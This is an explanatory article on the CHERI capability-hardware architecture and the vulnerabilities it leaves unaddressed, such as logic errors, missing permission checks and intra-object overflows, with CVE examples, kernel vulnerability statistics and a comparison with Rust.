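# Attacks that remain possible on CHERI capability hardware

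## What CHERI checks and what counts as a remaining attack

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor extension that replaces ordinary pointers, the numbers a program uses to find its data in memory, with capabilities. A capability is a pointer that carries its own limits, which the hardware checks on every memory access. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International started the project in 2010. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024), in *CHERI*, write that modest changes to the processor, small edits to the source code and a recompilation can make C and C++ programs safe from a large family of attacks.

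Several CHERI designs now exist. Arm's Morello is a prototype of the kind of processor used in data centres. CHERIoT, which began at Microsoft, is a much smaller design for embedded devices. In November 2025, the first ICENI chips, which SCI Semiconductor built around a CHERIoT core, were on their way back from the factory (CHERIoT, 2025). RISC-V International is standardising a CHERI version of the open RISC-V instruction set.

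CHERI does not stop every attack. Its residual attack surface consists of the flaws an attacker can still exploit when every CHERI check works as specified, and the ways to bypass or break those checks. What this includes depends on exactly what the hardware checks.

### A one-byte overflow

On a conventional processor, a C pointer is just an integer. The processor has no record of which object the programmer meant, so it will write to any address it is given, provided the surrounding page of memory is writable.

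A small example comes from a version of the nginx web server in which the organisers of an American government competition for automated bug-finding systems had planted vulnerabilities. The security researcher who publishes as roundofthree moved this version to CHERI. One function copies an email address from a request into a new buffer. It reserves one byte per character, copies the address, and then writes a zero byte to mark the end. If the address has twenty characters, the buffer has room for bytes 0 to 19, and the zero lands on byte 20, which belongs to whatever the memory allocator placed next.

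A stray zero written into a neighbouring object is often harmless, but if it changes a length, a flag or part of a pointer, the program carries on with a wrong value that an outsider helped to choose. Longer overflows let an attacker replace whole pointers, including those that determine which code runs next. These are memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory that does not belong to the object it is working on. *Introduction to CHERI*, by Watson, Moore and colleagues, motivates the work with figures showing that such bugs made up about 70 percent of Microsoft's catalogued vulnerabilities in each year from 2006 to 2018.

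### The capability

On a 64-bit machine a capability takes up 128 bits of memory plus one hidden bit. CTSRD-CHERI's *CHERI capabilities*, a page of the project's documentation, sets out the parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Address | Where the capability points (64 bits) |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest addresses it may reach, in compressed form |
| Permissions | Which operations it authorises, such as reading, writing or executing |
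| Object type | Whether the capability is sealed |
| Tag | One hidden bit that marks the capability as valid |

The tag distinguishes a capability from a large integer. Each aligned 16-byte block of memory has one tag, stored outside ordinary memory. Programs cannot set it directly, and if a program writes even one byte of ordinary data into the block, the hardware clears it. An attacker who overflows a buffer onto a stored capability can therefore destroy the capability but cannot turn it into a different one. Bytes received over a network cannot become a usable pointer either.

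Software sets the bounds. The heap allocator sets them when it hands out memory, the compiler sets them for stack variables, and the linker sets them for global data. To fit two bounds and an address into 128 bits, CHERI stores the bounds in a format similar to floating point, which is exact for small objects and coarser for large ones, so allocators have to align and pad large objects. *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) puts the size limit for exact bounds between 4 KiB and 1 MiB, depending on the format.

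A program cannot change a sealed capability or use it to access memory until an authorised operation unseals it. A sentry, short for "sealed entry", is a sealed capability to code. A program can jump to a sentry, which unseals it, but cannot change the address it points to. This lets one piece of software give another a function to call without letting the caller start partway through the function.

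### The access rule

Suppose a program tries to access *n* bytes, starting at address *a*, through some capability. The access succeeds only if

CHERI allows a memory access of *n* bytes at address *a* only if the capability's tag is 1, the capability is unsealed, it grants the permission needed, and the access is within its bounds (base ≤ *a* and *a* + *n* ≤ top).

Here "base" is the lowest address within the bounds and "top" is the first address beyond them. Loads need read permission and stores need write permission. Instruction fetches go through the same test, with execute as the permission, because the program counter is also a capability. The draft specification from RISC-V International (2024) requires every byte of every access to be within the bounds. The older protections still apply, so a capability with write permission does not allow a store to a page that the operating system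 has marked as read-only.

In one crash from the nginx experiment, the capability had its tag set, was unsealed, and allowed reading and writing. It covered 8,192 bytes, with base 0x41493000 and top 0x41495000. A one-byte read at 0x41493000 passes because the address *a* equals the base and *a* + 1 is below the top. The planted bug was a loop that searched backwards through the text for a dot and did not stop at the beginning, so its next read was at 0x41492FFF. The tag, seal and permission checks still passed, but the address was one byte below the base, so the processor raised an exception.

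The upper end works the same way. An eight-byte read at 0x41494FFC would start inside the region and finish at 0x41495004, four bytes past the top. The hardware blocks the whole read, even though the program could have read the first four bytes on their own. A conventional processor would very likely have carried out both reads.

### Authority never grows

The rule would be worth little if a program could widen its own bounds. CHERI therefore imposes a second rule, monotonicity, on every operation that makes one capability out of another. If the original covers the range from base to top with a set of permissions P, and the new one covers base′ to top′ with permissions P′, then

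> base ≤ base′, top′ ≤ top, and P′ ⊆ P.

From the 8,192-byte capability above, a program can derive one that covers only the 16 bytes starting at 0x41493100. From that smaller capability alone, it can never derive one that covers 32 bytes. Some instructions cannot express an increase at all. For example, a program changes permissions by masking bits out, which can only remove them. Other instructions can express an increase, but they return a result with its tag cleared. The program crashes only when it tries to use that result, which may be some time later.

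All authority comes from the capabilities that exist when the machine starts. CTSRD-CHERI's *Architectural rules for capability use* describes how the firmware starts with capabilities to all of memory and passes them to the boot loader, then to the operating system, and finally to the application. They can be narrowed at each step. Code can reach only what the capabilities in its registers cover, plus whatever is covered by further capabilities it can load through them.

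The two deliberate exceptions are a jump through sealed capabilities and the switch to an exception handler, both of which can unlock authority that the caller did not have. Each passes control at the same moment to other code, which is supposed to use the extra authority properly. Machine-checked proofs cover the main security properties of two CHERI instruction sets, Morello's and an earlier one based on the MIPS processor. These proofs apply to the instruction sets as written down, so they don't rule out flaws in a particular chip or in the trusted code that a jump leads to.

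### The software around the check

How much protection the access rule provides depends on how software uses capabilities. In pure-capability code every pointer is a capability, while in hybrid code pointers are integers unless they are marked as capabilities. The processor implicitly checks accesses through integer pointers against the default data capability. If that capability covers the whole program's memory, the bounds check on these accesses provides little protection.

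Capabilities to heap memory also remain valid after a program frees that memory. CheriBSD, the version of the FreeBSD operating system adapted to CHERI, deals with this by revocation. It keeps freed memory in quarantine, and the allocator reuses the memory only after a sweep through the program has invalidated the leftover capabilities. Until that sweep, the program can still use them to access the freed memory.

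Capabilities can also restrict whole components of a program. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) describes compartmentalisation as dividing a program into smaller components with limited privilege. On CHERI, a compartment can access only the memory for which it has capabilities, so a compromised image decoder, for example, need not expose passwords held elsewhere in the same program.

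In speculative execution, the processor guesses which instructions it will need, runs them before it knows whether the guess is right, and discards their results if it was wrong. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the time a memory access takes, from which an observer can infer secret data.

### Why a residue remains

The access rule determines whether a program may access certain bytes, but not whether it should access them at that time, for that user and purpose.

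A web shop that stores invoices for all its customers must be able to read every invoice, so it holds capabilities to all of them. Suppose a customer logs in and requests someone else's invoice number, and the programmer has forgotten to check that the requester owns the invoice. The program reads the record through a valid, unsealed, readable capability, within its bounds. Every CHERI check passes, and the program sends the invoice to the wrong person. Tighter bounds would not help, because the program must still be able to read the same bytes when the rightful owner requests them.

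RISC-V International's draft states that CHERI "does not prevent the expression of vulnerable software designs". CHERI is meant to leave attackers with fewer moves and less to gain from each. The web shop is an example of a confused deputy, a program that uses a privilege it rightly holds on behalf of someone who lacks it. CHERI helps with one version of this problem, provided the software picks the right capability. If a kernel receives a capability to a user's buffer and works only through that capability, it cannot overrun the buffer, even though it has access to everything else by other routes.

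Some memory bugs fall outside the rule too. In their 2024 overview, Watson and colleagues leave uninitialised memory to existing software remedies, such as zeroing it before use. They also decline to enforce types in general, because much working C code converts between unrelated pointer types. CTSRD-CHERI's *Limitations to CHERI C/C++ memory safety* also lists gaps such as leftover pointers to the stack and the side effects of compiler optimisation. In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, written at Microsoft's security response centre, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) judged CHERI excellent against out-of-bounds accesses but found that more was needed against misuse of freed memory and type confusion.

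### Unaffected, weakened or turned into a crash

CHERI may leave a bug unaffected, as with the invoices. It may weaken the bug, so that an attacker gets less out of it or has to work harder. Or it may turn the bug into a crash.

The nginx experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the last two. It covered fourteen planted bugs and two others found during the work. One of the sixteen was in Linux-only code that never ran on CheriBSD. Of the other fifteen, eleven immediately caused a hardware fault, including every reachable buffer overflow. Two of the eleven were null-pointer errors, which normally crash a conventional machine as well. The remaining four involved freed memory. Two of these did not trap at all, and two stopped the program only if the allocator was set to abort when it detected the same memory being freed twice.

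An attacker could still use one of the silent bugs to read privileged information from freed memory before revocation, but could no longer get the heap addresses that would help with a further attack. This is a weakened bug, but roundofthree lists it as mitigated, under a stated definition that counts any bug whose impact CHERI eliminates or reduces. The definition is reasonable, but it means that a "mitigated" bug can still leak information. The organisers planted only memory errors, so the experiment could not have found an unaffected bug and cannot be used to estimate how common those are.

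A larger sample supports the same conclusion. Watson and colleagues write that Microsoft reported that CHERI, with protection for freed memory included, would reliably mitigate over two thirds of memory-safety vulnerabilities. That would leave less than a third of those vulnerabilities, plus all the bugs unrelated to memory safety.

A crash is the best of the three outcomes, but it is still a success for an attacker who wants to take down the service. When the nginx process failed a check, the operating system ended it immediately. Ending a program when a check fails, instead of letting it continue in a corrupted state, is called fail-stop behaviour. It stops an attacker who wants data or control. Nginx will start a new worker process to replace the dead one, but the connections that the old worker was serving are lost, and the attacker can send the same request again.

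CHERI can make this kind of attack easier. The one-byte overflow described earlier was discovered because an ordinary request containing a plain email address crashed the worker. On a conventional machine, the stray zero might have landed in unused padding thousands of times without anyone noticing. With CHERI, every such request crashes the worker until someone fixes the code.

A failed check raises an exception, which the operating system may pass to the program to handle. A program that has put the faulty component in a compartment may be able to restart that component alone. Watson and colleagues admit that it is not trivial to decide whether a reliable crash is enough to call a vulnerability mitigated. It usually is for a web server with spare workers, but an attacker who wants to stop a pump may only need to crash its controller.

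### Four attackers

Which attacks remain also depends on the attacker. The most familiar kind only sends input, such as a web request, an image or a network packet. The program's own code is flawed but not malicious, and the attacker has to make it misuse the capabilities it already holds. Every bug in the nginx experiment falls into this category.

An attacker who runs code inside a compartment has much more power. The code may have arrived as a malicious library, or the attacker may have taken over a sound component. Watson and colleagues describe the step from the first case to this one as a move from the "imperfect programmer" to the "malicious programmer". This attacker chooses the instructions, so the compiler's narrow bounds no longer protect anything inside the compartment. The defence now depends on the hardware rules, the capabilities the compartment received, and how carefully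 other components handle its calls.

Another kind of attacker runs code on the same processor as the victim, perhaps in a separate program with no capability to the victim's memory, and measures how long operations take. Capabilities do not control timing, so a secret may leak without any memory access that CHERI would refuse.

The fourth attacker can disturb the hardware itself, for instance by briefly disrupting its power supply. Some disturbances need no physical contact. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Watson, Barnes and colleagues (2023) state in *Arm Morello Programme* that Morello is not meant to resist Rowhammer, power glitching, speculative-execution attacks or side-channel attacks, because the Arm processor it derives from was not built to resist them. Morello is one prototype, and another chip could do better, but the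 access rule depends on the capability's bits being correct. If a fault sets a tag or moves a bound, the processor will apply the rule to a capability that should not exist. RISC-V International defines checks for malformed capabilities, but describes them as much less rigorous than ordinary memory error detection and leaves most of them optional.

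## Logic, authorization and resource errors

The access rule applies to one memory access at a time. A program can make a wrong decision, wait forever or use up all its memory even when the rule allows every access, so an attacker does not need to bypass a check to cause these failures.

Command injection is another example, like the web shop that sent a customer someone else's invoice. Suppose a home router has a settings page for testing the connection to another machine. The program behind the page takes the machine's name from a form and inserts it into a line of text, which it passes to the command shell. If the program does not filter the name, a visitor can add a second command to it. The program copies the text into a buffer that is big enough, and the shell reads it through a valid capability. Because the shell is designed to interpret text as commands, it runs the visitor's command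 with the router's own rights. CHERI's tags don't prevent this, because the attacker does not need to forge a pointer. *Redesigning Hardware to Support Security* (Farrow, 2022) counts parsing and logic errors among the problems that CHERI leaves in place.

Kernel components must also call one another in the right order and at the right time. For example, code that holds a spinlock, a lock for which other processors wait in a tight loop, must not sleep. A driver breaks this rule if it requests memory while holding a spinlock and omits the flag that forbids the allocator to wait. The driver may then sleep while holding the lock, and any code that needs the lock hangs. The lock is an ordinary variable to which all the code involved has valid capabilities, and CHERI does not track the required order of calls. CHERI can help only if the mistake later causes an invalid memory access, such as when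 a driver fails to cancel a scheduled task and the task then accesses heap memory that the driver has freed.

### A missing privilege check

CVE-2020-25284 is a publicly catalogued vulnerability in Linux's driver for RADOS block devices, which are virtual disks that store their contents on a cluster of servers. An administrator attaches one of these disks to a machine by writing a line of text to one control file, and detaches it by writing to another.

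Traditionally, the root user, who has user ID 0, may do anything on a Linux machine. Most services need only a little of that power, so Linux also splits it into separate privileges that a process can give up. Linux calls these privileges capabilities, but they are entries in the kernel's records and have nothing to do with CHERI capabilities. CAP_SYS_ADMIN is the one for general system administration.

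The rbd disk driver did not check whether a process had the CAP_SYS_ADMIN privilege. Its only protection was that root owned its control files and no other user could write to them. Ilya Dryomov, who wrote the fix, explained that a process with user ID 0 could create and delete rbd disks "even after it drops all privileges". Gray (2020) forwarded his message to Ubuntu's kernel developers as *rbd: require global CAP_SYS_ADMIN for mapping and unmapping*. An attacker who took over a service running as user ID 0 could therefore remove disks from the machine even if the service had dropped its privileges.

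On a CHERI machine, the attacking process would write its line of text to the control file, and the kernel would allow the write because the process's user ID matches the file's owner. The driver would then read the text through a capability to the buffer that holds it and remove the disk from its list, changing only data that belongs to the driver. The driver would do the same for a legitimate administrator. The fix adds the same two lines to the start of four functions, which now return an error unless the caller has CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Linux's other virtual disk drivers already had this check.

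A stricter programming language would not have supplied those two lines. Li, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Rust for Linux*, examined 240 vulnerabilities in Linux drivers to see which would disappear if the drivers were rewritten in Rust, a language whose compiler enforces memory safety. Seven were permission errors, and Rust would have prevented none of them. As a partial remedy, they suggest that trusted code wrap the driver's functions and check the caller's rights first. This would have worked for the disk driver, where the check belongs at the beginning. It does not work when the check depends on information that only becomes available partway through the function, and somebody still has to choose the right privilege for each wrapper.

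Least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the rights it needs, limits the damage an error can do but does not fix the error. The workaround in Red Hat's *CVE-2020-25284* applied this principle by stopping Linux from loading the driver, which is not an option for a storage node that needs it. FreeBSD's Capsicum is more flexible because it lets a program open the files and connections it needs, then give up the ability to open more. An attacker who takes over such a program cannot make it connect to a new machine, but can still misuse everything it already has open. Farrow reports that developers have adapted more than 50 FreeBSD programs to Capsicum, and that the work takes a better than average programmer. Compartments built on CHERI apply the same principle within one program, which is why Watson, Woodruff and colleagues expected them to mitigate a broader range of attacks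 than memory protection does.

### A loop that never ends

CVE-2018-6918 was a flaw in FreeBSD's code for IPsec, a set of protocols that encrypt and authenticate network traffic. A packet can carry a series of options, each with a short header that gives the option's length. The parser uses this length to find the next option. FreeBSD's *ipsec crash or denial of service* (2018) explains that the length did not include the header itself, but the parser moved ahead by the length alone.

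Suppose the header takes up two bytes and the parser is at byte 8. If the length is 6, the next option begins at byte 16. The parser goes to byte 14, which is wrong but still further on. If the length is 0, the next option begins at byte 10, but the parser stays at byte 8 and reads the same header again and again.

All these reads are inside the packet, so CHERI allows them, and it does not limit how many there are. The loop never yields the processor, so anyone who could send the machine a suitable packet could hang it remotely. The same notice mentions pointer and offset mistakes in the handling of IPv4 options. CHERI might have caught those if they had led to accesses outside the packet's buffer.

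Rust does not guarantee that a loop ends, and the driver study counted two endless loops that Rust would not have prevented. A mathematical proof can guarantee this. seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification describes. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind much of this work, reports that the proof rules out endless loops in kernel calls. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, it also rules out memory leaks, arithmetic overflows and null-pointer errors, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. A separate proof shows that, if the system's designers have set it up correctly, a faulty program running on seL4 cannot adversely affect trusted programs that they have separated from it. The faulty program may still get its own permission decisions wrong. Linux has more than 40 million lines of code and no comparable proof.

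### One overflow, two outcomes

An integer overflow occurs when the result of a calculation needs more bits than the program has set aside for it. If two numbers *x* and *y* are added in *w* bits, the processor keeps only

> (*x* + *y*) mod 2^*w*,

and a sum that should be very large wraps round to a small one. CHERI does not check arithmetic on ordinary integers. What it does about the wrong number depends on where the program uses it.

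CVE-2025-22081 is a vulnerability in Linux's driver for the NTFS file system. The driver reads an index from a disk that an attacker may have prepared. Before using an index entry, it checks that the entry fits by adding the size of the entry's fixed part to the entry's offset and comparing the sum with the end of the index. On a 32-bit machine, that sum can wrap. In a simplified version, the fixed part is 16 bytes and the disk gives an offset of 4,294,967,288, which is 2^32 − 8. The sum should be 2^32 + 8, but it wraps to 8, which is well before the end of the index, so the check passes.

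If the driver now adds the offset to the buffer's starting address, the result wraps too and comes out eight bytes before the buffer. A conventional processor would read whatever is there. With CHERI the address is below the base of the buffer's capability, so the read raises an exception, even though the driver's own check had approved it. (If the index were part of a larger allocation with a single set of bounds, the read might stay inside them and pass.)

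When a large IPv6 packet arrives in fragments, FreeBSD reassembles them and calculates the total length. In CVE-2023-3107, this calculation could overflow. The length field of an IPv6 packet has 16 bits, so fragments totalling 65,544 bytes would get a recorded length of 8. The kernel then passes the wrong length along with the packet as a plain number, which later code may compare with other numbers or use to choose a branch. CHERI can catch the error only if the kernel uses that number to compute an address outside a capability's bounds.

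Rust can catch an overflow at the addition itself, whatever the number is used for, if the developer turns on a compiler option that release builds often leave off. The Rust framework for Linux drivers turns it on by default. An overflow then causes a panic (an emergency stop), which in a kernel is itself a denial of service. To avoid the panic, the programmer has to use special versions of the arithmetic operations and handle the failure explicitly. Li and colleagues found that the three Rust drivers they examined did this only occasionally.

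### Counting 439 kernel vulnerabilities

Evidence on how common such errors are in real software comes from *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, a 2025 study by Li, Zhang and colleagues of 439 catalogued vulnerabilities in Linux and FreeBSD. The same group at the University of Utah had done the work on Rust.

FreeBSD contributed 101 cases from 11 years. Because this is a small number, another 338 were added from Linux. Of these, 234 came from the driver study and 100 were picked at random from those discovered in 2025, by which time Linux's developers were assigning catalogue numbers themselves, and to a much wider range of flaws. The remaining four are unexplained. At least two people analysed each vulnerability.

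Each case has a recorded cause, which is the programmer's mistake, and a manifestation, which is what goes wrong when the kernel runs. A forgotten terminating zero and a mistaken idea of a structure's size are different causes, but both can manifest as an access beyond the end of a buffer. One cause can also have many manifestations. Of the 83 vulnerabilities that came from poor validation of input, 52 led to out-of-bounds accesses, 15 to the use of invalid pointers, and the rest to anything from a panic to an access-control violation. CHERI responds only to what happens at run time, so whether it can block a vulnerability depends on the manifestation. The verdicts therefore rest on people reading and sorting bug reports, not on trying 439 attacks on CHERI hardware.

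By this reckoning CHERI blocks 267 of the vulnerabilities, or 61 percent, if the kernel has revocation. It leaves 172:

| Manifestation | Linux | FreeBSD | Total | Share of the 172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access-control violation | 10 | 26 | 36 | 21% |
| Use of uninitialised memory | 15 | 16 | 31 | 18% |
| High-level specification violation | 18 | 10 | 28 | 16% |
| Resource leak | 24 | 0 | 24 | 14% |
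| Failure to release the processor | 23 | 1 | 24 | 14% |
| Double free | 14 | 0 | 14 | 8% |
| Explicit exception or panic | 11 | 3 | 14 | 8% |
| Control-flow violation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 115 | 57 | 172 | 100% |

Uninitialised memory and double frees, 45 cases together, are memory errors that the access rule does not cover. In the single control-flow violation, a driver trusted a user-supplied structure that led to function pointers. The other 126 cases, almost three quarters, are the kind of error described so far, in which the kernel uses its memory properly but does the wrong thing.

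These categories cover more causes than their names suggest. Of the 36 access-control violations, half came from missing or faulty permission checks, 11 from general logic errors, and the rest from bad input, flawed designs and one mistake about which structure contained a given field. Endless loops caused only four of the 24 failures to release the processor, while misused locks and similar mechanisms caused eight. In CVE-2023-2269, for example, a thread that had locked a structure for writing indirectly tried to lock it again for reading, and deadlocked because it was waiting for a lock it already held.

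In 33 of the 439 cases, the code worked as designed, but the design was flawed. For example, one driver's error path deliberately stopped the whole kernel (CVE-2021-26931). CHERI does not prevent 23 of these 33 flaws. The seL4 approach is also limited here, because proving that code matches its specification does not help if the specification is wrong. seL4's developers warn that the proofs may not capture everything users expect of the kernel.

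The 61 percent figure depends heavily on revocation. CheriBSD revokes leftover capabilities in ordinary programs, but at the time of the study it did not do so in its kernel. Kernels allocate and free memory very often (Linux does it for every network packet), and Li and colleagues are not sure that a practical kernel scheme is possible. Without one, another 113 use-after-free vulnerabilities remain, which raises the total from 172 to 285 of the 439, or 65 percent, and makes use after free the largest remaining group.

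The proportions also depend on the sample. Access-control violations make up 26 percent of the FreeBSD cases but only 3 percent of the Linux ones, probably partly because most of the Linux cases come from drivers, which seldom enforce security policy. The FreeBSD figure may be closer to what an attacker would find in a whole kernel, but it is based on 101 vulnerabilities that one project chose to publish. Neither figure is a good guide to web applications, which may make far more decisions about who can see what.

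### How much damage the remainder can do

Of the 172 cases, 62 (36 percent) are resource leaks, failures to release the processor or panics, which let an attacker deny service but not take control. A typical leak was in a Linux network driver that, in one configuration, did not free packets after handling them (CVE-2022-3526), so each packet permanently used up a little kernel memory. Some specification violations also deny service, for example when the kernel does not limit how much memory a request can claim.

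Li and colleagues stress that CHERI blocks the most severe vulnerabilities, which let an attacker read or write kernel memory and from there perhaps take over the machine. This is a fair description of how most kernel exploits work, but the study does not rate individual cases by severity, so its counts do not show that the blocked vulnerabilities are the most severe. Some access-control violations are serious without any memory corruption. For example, a missing check in FreeBSD (CVE-2020-25584) let a privileged process inside a jail, FreeBSD's form of container, move its root directory outside the jail if it had permission to mount file systems. The process could escape with a few ordinary requests, without the memory exploit that an attacker would normally need to get out of a container.

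The number of blocked vulnerabilities also overstates how much CHERI helps. Sixty of the 267 are uses of an invalid pointer, most often a null pointer. A conventional kernel usually crashes on those too, so CHERI changes little for many of them. If we exclude all sixty, which is somewhat too strict, CHERI makes a difference in 207 cases with revocation (47 percent) and 94 without it (21 percent).

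Even when CHERI blocks an attack, the attacker may still be able to stop the machine. A language model discovered CVE-2026-4747, a stack buffer overflow in FreeBSD that let remote attackers run their own code in the kernel. A Cambridge researcher reproduced the first step of the attack on CheriBSD, and the processor stopped it with a bounds violation before it could corrupt memory. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* describes the outcome as a denial of service and lowers the impact from critical to high, on the grounds that an unexpected reboot is far better than an attacker in full control. This is clearly right for most machines, but a kernel crash, unlike the crash of an nginx worker, stops every program on the machine.

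### The comparison with Rust

Li and colleagues compared CHERI directly with Rust on the 234 vulnerabilities from the driver study. CHERI blocks 166 of them (70 percent) with revocation and 89 (38 percent) without it, while Rust blocks 198 (84 percent). But Rust requires rewriting the drivers, whereas the main work of converting FreeBSD's kernel to pure-capability code took seven months, and most drivers then needed only small changes.

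Rust's 84 percent also depends partly on careful programming. In the earlier study, Rust automatically removed only 82 of 240 vulnerabilities. Another 113 were removed only if the programmer followed particular practices, such as handling a failed bounds check instead of letting it cause a panic. The remaining 45 persisted whatever the programmer did.

Rust's advantage lies entirely in the cases that break no rule of CHERI's. There are 68 of these among the 234:

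| Manifestation | Cases | Blocked by CHERI | Blocked by Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource leak | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Double free | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| Use of uninitialised memory | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Failure to release the processor | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Access-control violation | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Explicit exception or panic | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| High-level specification violation | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Most of Rust's gain comes from preventing leaks and double frees. Rust gives every value a single owner and frees it when the owner is finished with it, so the programmer has fewer chances to free something twice or not at all. Missing steps in the interactions between a driver and the kernel are harder to prevent, and Rust and CHERI each block three of six such errors. Session types could in principle help, because they write the permitted order of steps into a program's types and let the compiler reject any other order,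 but Li and colleagues found no convenient way to use them in Rust.

CHERI in turn catches six memory errors that would remain in Rust: four out-of-bounds accesses and two uses of freed memory. They came from mistakes such as poor input validation and faulty logic, which rewriting the driver in Rust would not correct. A driver with CHERI, revocation and Rust would still have 30 of the 234 vulnerabilities. Seven of the 30 are access-control violations. Rust prevents the eighth such violation only because its cause was a type error, the mistaken structure mentioned above. Neither CHERI nor Rust blocks any of the seven vulnerabilities in the sample that began as permission errors.

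## Overflows inside an allocation

CHERI blocks an out-of-bounds access that leaves its allocation, but an access can run past the end of an array and still stay within the capability's bounds, because those bounds normally cover the whole allocation. A structure with five fields gets one set of bounds, and a pointer to any of the fields can reach the other four. *SoK* (2018), a survey of tools that detect memory errors, calls a write from one field into another an intra-object overflow. Li and colleagues counted all 94 out-of-bounds accesses in their kernel sample as errors that CHERI blocks, which is right only for those that leave their allocation.

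### A name and a flag

Suppose a server keeps a record for each user, with 16 bytes for the name followed by a one-byte flag, `is_admin`, which is 1 for administrators and 0 for everyone else. The allocator places the 17-byte record at address 0x2000 and returns a capability with base 0x2000 and top 0x2011.

When a user changes their name, the server copies the new name into the record one byte at a time and trusts the length given in the request. An attacker sends sixteen letters followed by a seventeenth byte with the value 1. The first sixteen writes fill the name, from 0x2000 to 0x200F, and the seventeenth goes to 0x2010. The access rule requires *a* + 1 ≤ top, and 0x2010 + 1 equals top, 0x2011, so the write passes and the attacker becomes an administrator. An eighteenth byte would go to 0x2011 and raise an exception, so the attacker has to stop at seventeen.

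Sub-object bounds restrict a capability to one field. With them, the copying code gets a capability with the same base but a top of 0x2010, so the seventeenth write faults before it changes the flag.

| Address written | What is there | Default bounds (0x2000 to 0x2011) | Sub-object bounds (0x2000 to 0x2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x1FFF | Memory before the record | Fault | Fault |
| 0x2000 to 0x200F | Name | Allowed | Allowed |
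| 0x2010 | `is_admin` | Allowed | Fault |
| 0x2011 | Memory after the record | Fault | Fault |

A training exercise reproduces this kind of overflow on an emulated processor. In the CHERI Alliance's *Answers*, a 128-byte buffer and an integer share a 132-byte object, and a loop that runs one step too far writes 129 bytes. The capability covers all 132 bytes, so the CHERI program overwrites part of the integer just as the conventional one does. The University of Cambridge's *Explore Subobject Bounds* has students recompile a similar program with sub-object bounds, which catch the overflow.

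A write that exceeds a capability's bounds may not cause a fault. C does not define what an out-of-bounds write does, so a compiler that detects one may delete it. According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Compiler optimizations and undefined behavior*, a later read may then return the value that the deleted write would have stored. No other object is corrupted, but the program continues instead of stopping.

### Pointers, flags and lengths

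If the record had a pointer after the name instead of a flag, the seventeenth byte would clear the pointer's tag, and the server would crash the next time it used the pointer. An integer such as `is_admin` has no tag, and the processor keeps no record of which code wrote it, so a 1 written by an overflow is identical to a 1 written by the server's own administration code.

On conventional machines, attackers have mostly used intra-object overflows to reach pointers. Richardson (2020), in *Complete spatial safety for C and C++ using CHERI capabilities*, cites a 2008 attack on Linux's `vmsplice()` call, in which an overflow inside an object led the kernel to call a function of the attacker's choice. On CHERI, tags stop an overflow from forging a function pointer, so Richardson expects attackers to target other fields, to push a program into an invalid state or break an assumption its code relies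 on.

If an overwritten length describes a separate buffer, the capability to that buffer keeps its own bounds, so the program faults when it uses the false length to access memory past the end. If the data is in the same allocation as the length, the program can read or overwrite the rest of that allocation without a fault.

### Narrowing bounds in the compiler

Richardson's doctoral thesis introduced CheriSH (CHERI sub-object hardening), in which the compiler can add an instruction that narrows a capability to part of an object when the program makes a pointer to that part. It can do this when C code takes the address of a field, passes an embedded array to a function or looks up an element of a fixed-size array, and for references in C++. The memory accesses themselves need no extra check.

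The narrow bounds also hold in code compiled without CheriSH. A library function that receives the 16-byte capability to the name cannot widen its bounds, even if the function is written in assembly language.

How much the compiler should narrow is not always obvious. A pointer to the third element of an array may be meant for that element alone or for a loop over the whole array. A union, a set of alternative fields that share the same bytes, raises a similar question. CheriSH has six levels of strictness:

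| Level | What the compiler narrows |
|---|---|
| Conservative (the default) | Nothing smaller than the whole object |
| References-only | C++ references |
| Subobject-safe | Also pointers to fields, but a pointer to an array element keeps the whole array and a pointer to a union member keeps the whole union |
| Aggressive | Also union members, and single array elements if the index is a variable |
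| Very-aggressive | Also single array elements if the index is a constant |
| Everywhere-unsafe | Everything, unless an annotation forbids it |

Richardson recommends the subobject-safe level, which is meant to stop overflows between the fields of a structure without requiring changes to most existing code. This level would protect the `is_admin` flag. CTSRD-CHERI's *Opportunistic subobject bounds* explains that sub-object bounds are off by default because they may require changes to source code. The project is considering turning some of them on by default.

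### Code that needs the wider bounds

The best-known obstacle is an idiom called container-of, named after a Linux macro. Kernels often chain objects into a list by embedding a small link structure in each one. The list code handles only the links, so a program finds the object containing a link by subtracting the link's offset within the object from the link's address.

Suppose a 48-byte object at 0x3000 has a number at the start and a link at offset 16. The link is two capabilities long, so it occupies 0x3010 to 0x302F. Container-of subtracts 16 from 0x3010 to get 0x3000, and the program reads the number there. This works with whole-object bounds, but with sub-object bounds the capability begins at 0x3010, so the read faults even though the program is correct. No calculation on the narrower capability can restore access to the first 16 bytes, because a capability's authority never grows.

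The programmer can mark the link so that pointers to it keep the wider bounds. To find the fields that need the mark, Richardson changed FreeBSD's version of the macro so that the compiler rejects it on an unmarked field. The mark makes the program work but gives up the protection for that field. In an exercise with such a list, the University of Cambridge's *Answers* notes that marking the link type leaves the program largely as it was without sub-object bounds. A stray write through a link can then reach the number again.

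Container-of can also cause a vulnerability by itself. In CVE-2023-1076, Linux's tap driver, which provides virtual network devices, passed a socket structure to a function that initializes it. The function assumed that the socket was part of a particular larger structure and used container-of to reach that structure and read the owner's user ID. The tap driver had embedded its socket in a different structure, so the function could record the wrong user ID, which led to an access-control violation. Li and colleagues trace only this one of their 439 kernel vulnerabilities to container-of. They conclude that CHERI does not block it, because a capability to the socket would have to allow access to the structure that contains it. Bounds around the socket alone would have stopped the bad read, but they would also have broken every correct call to the function.

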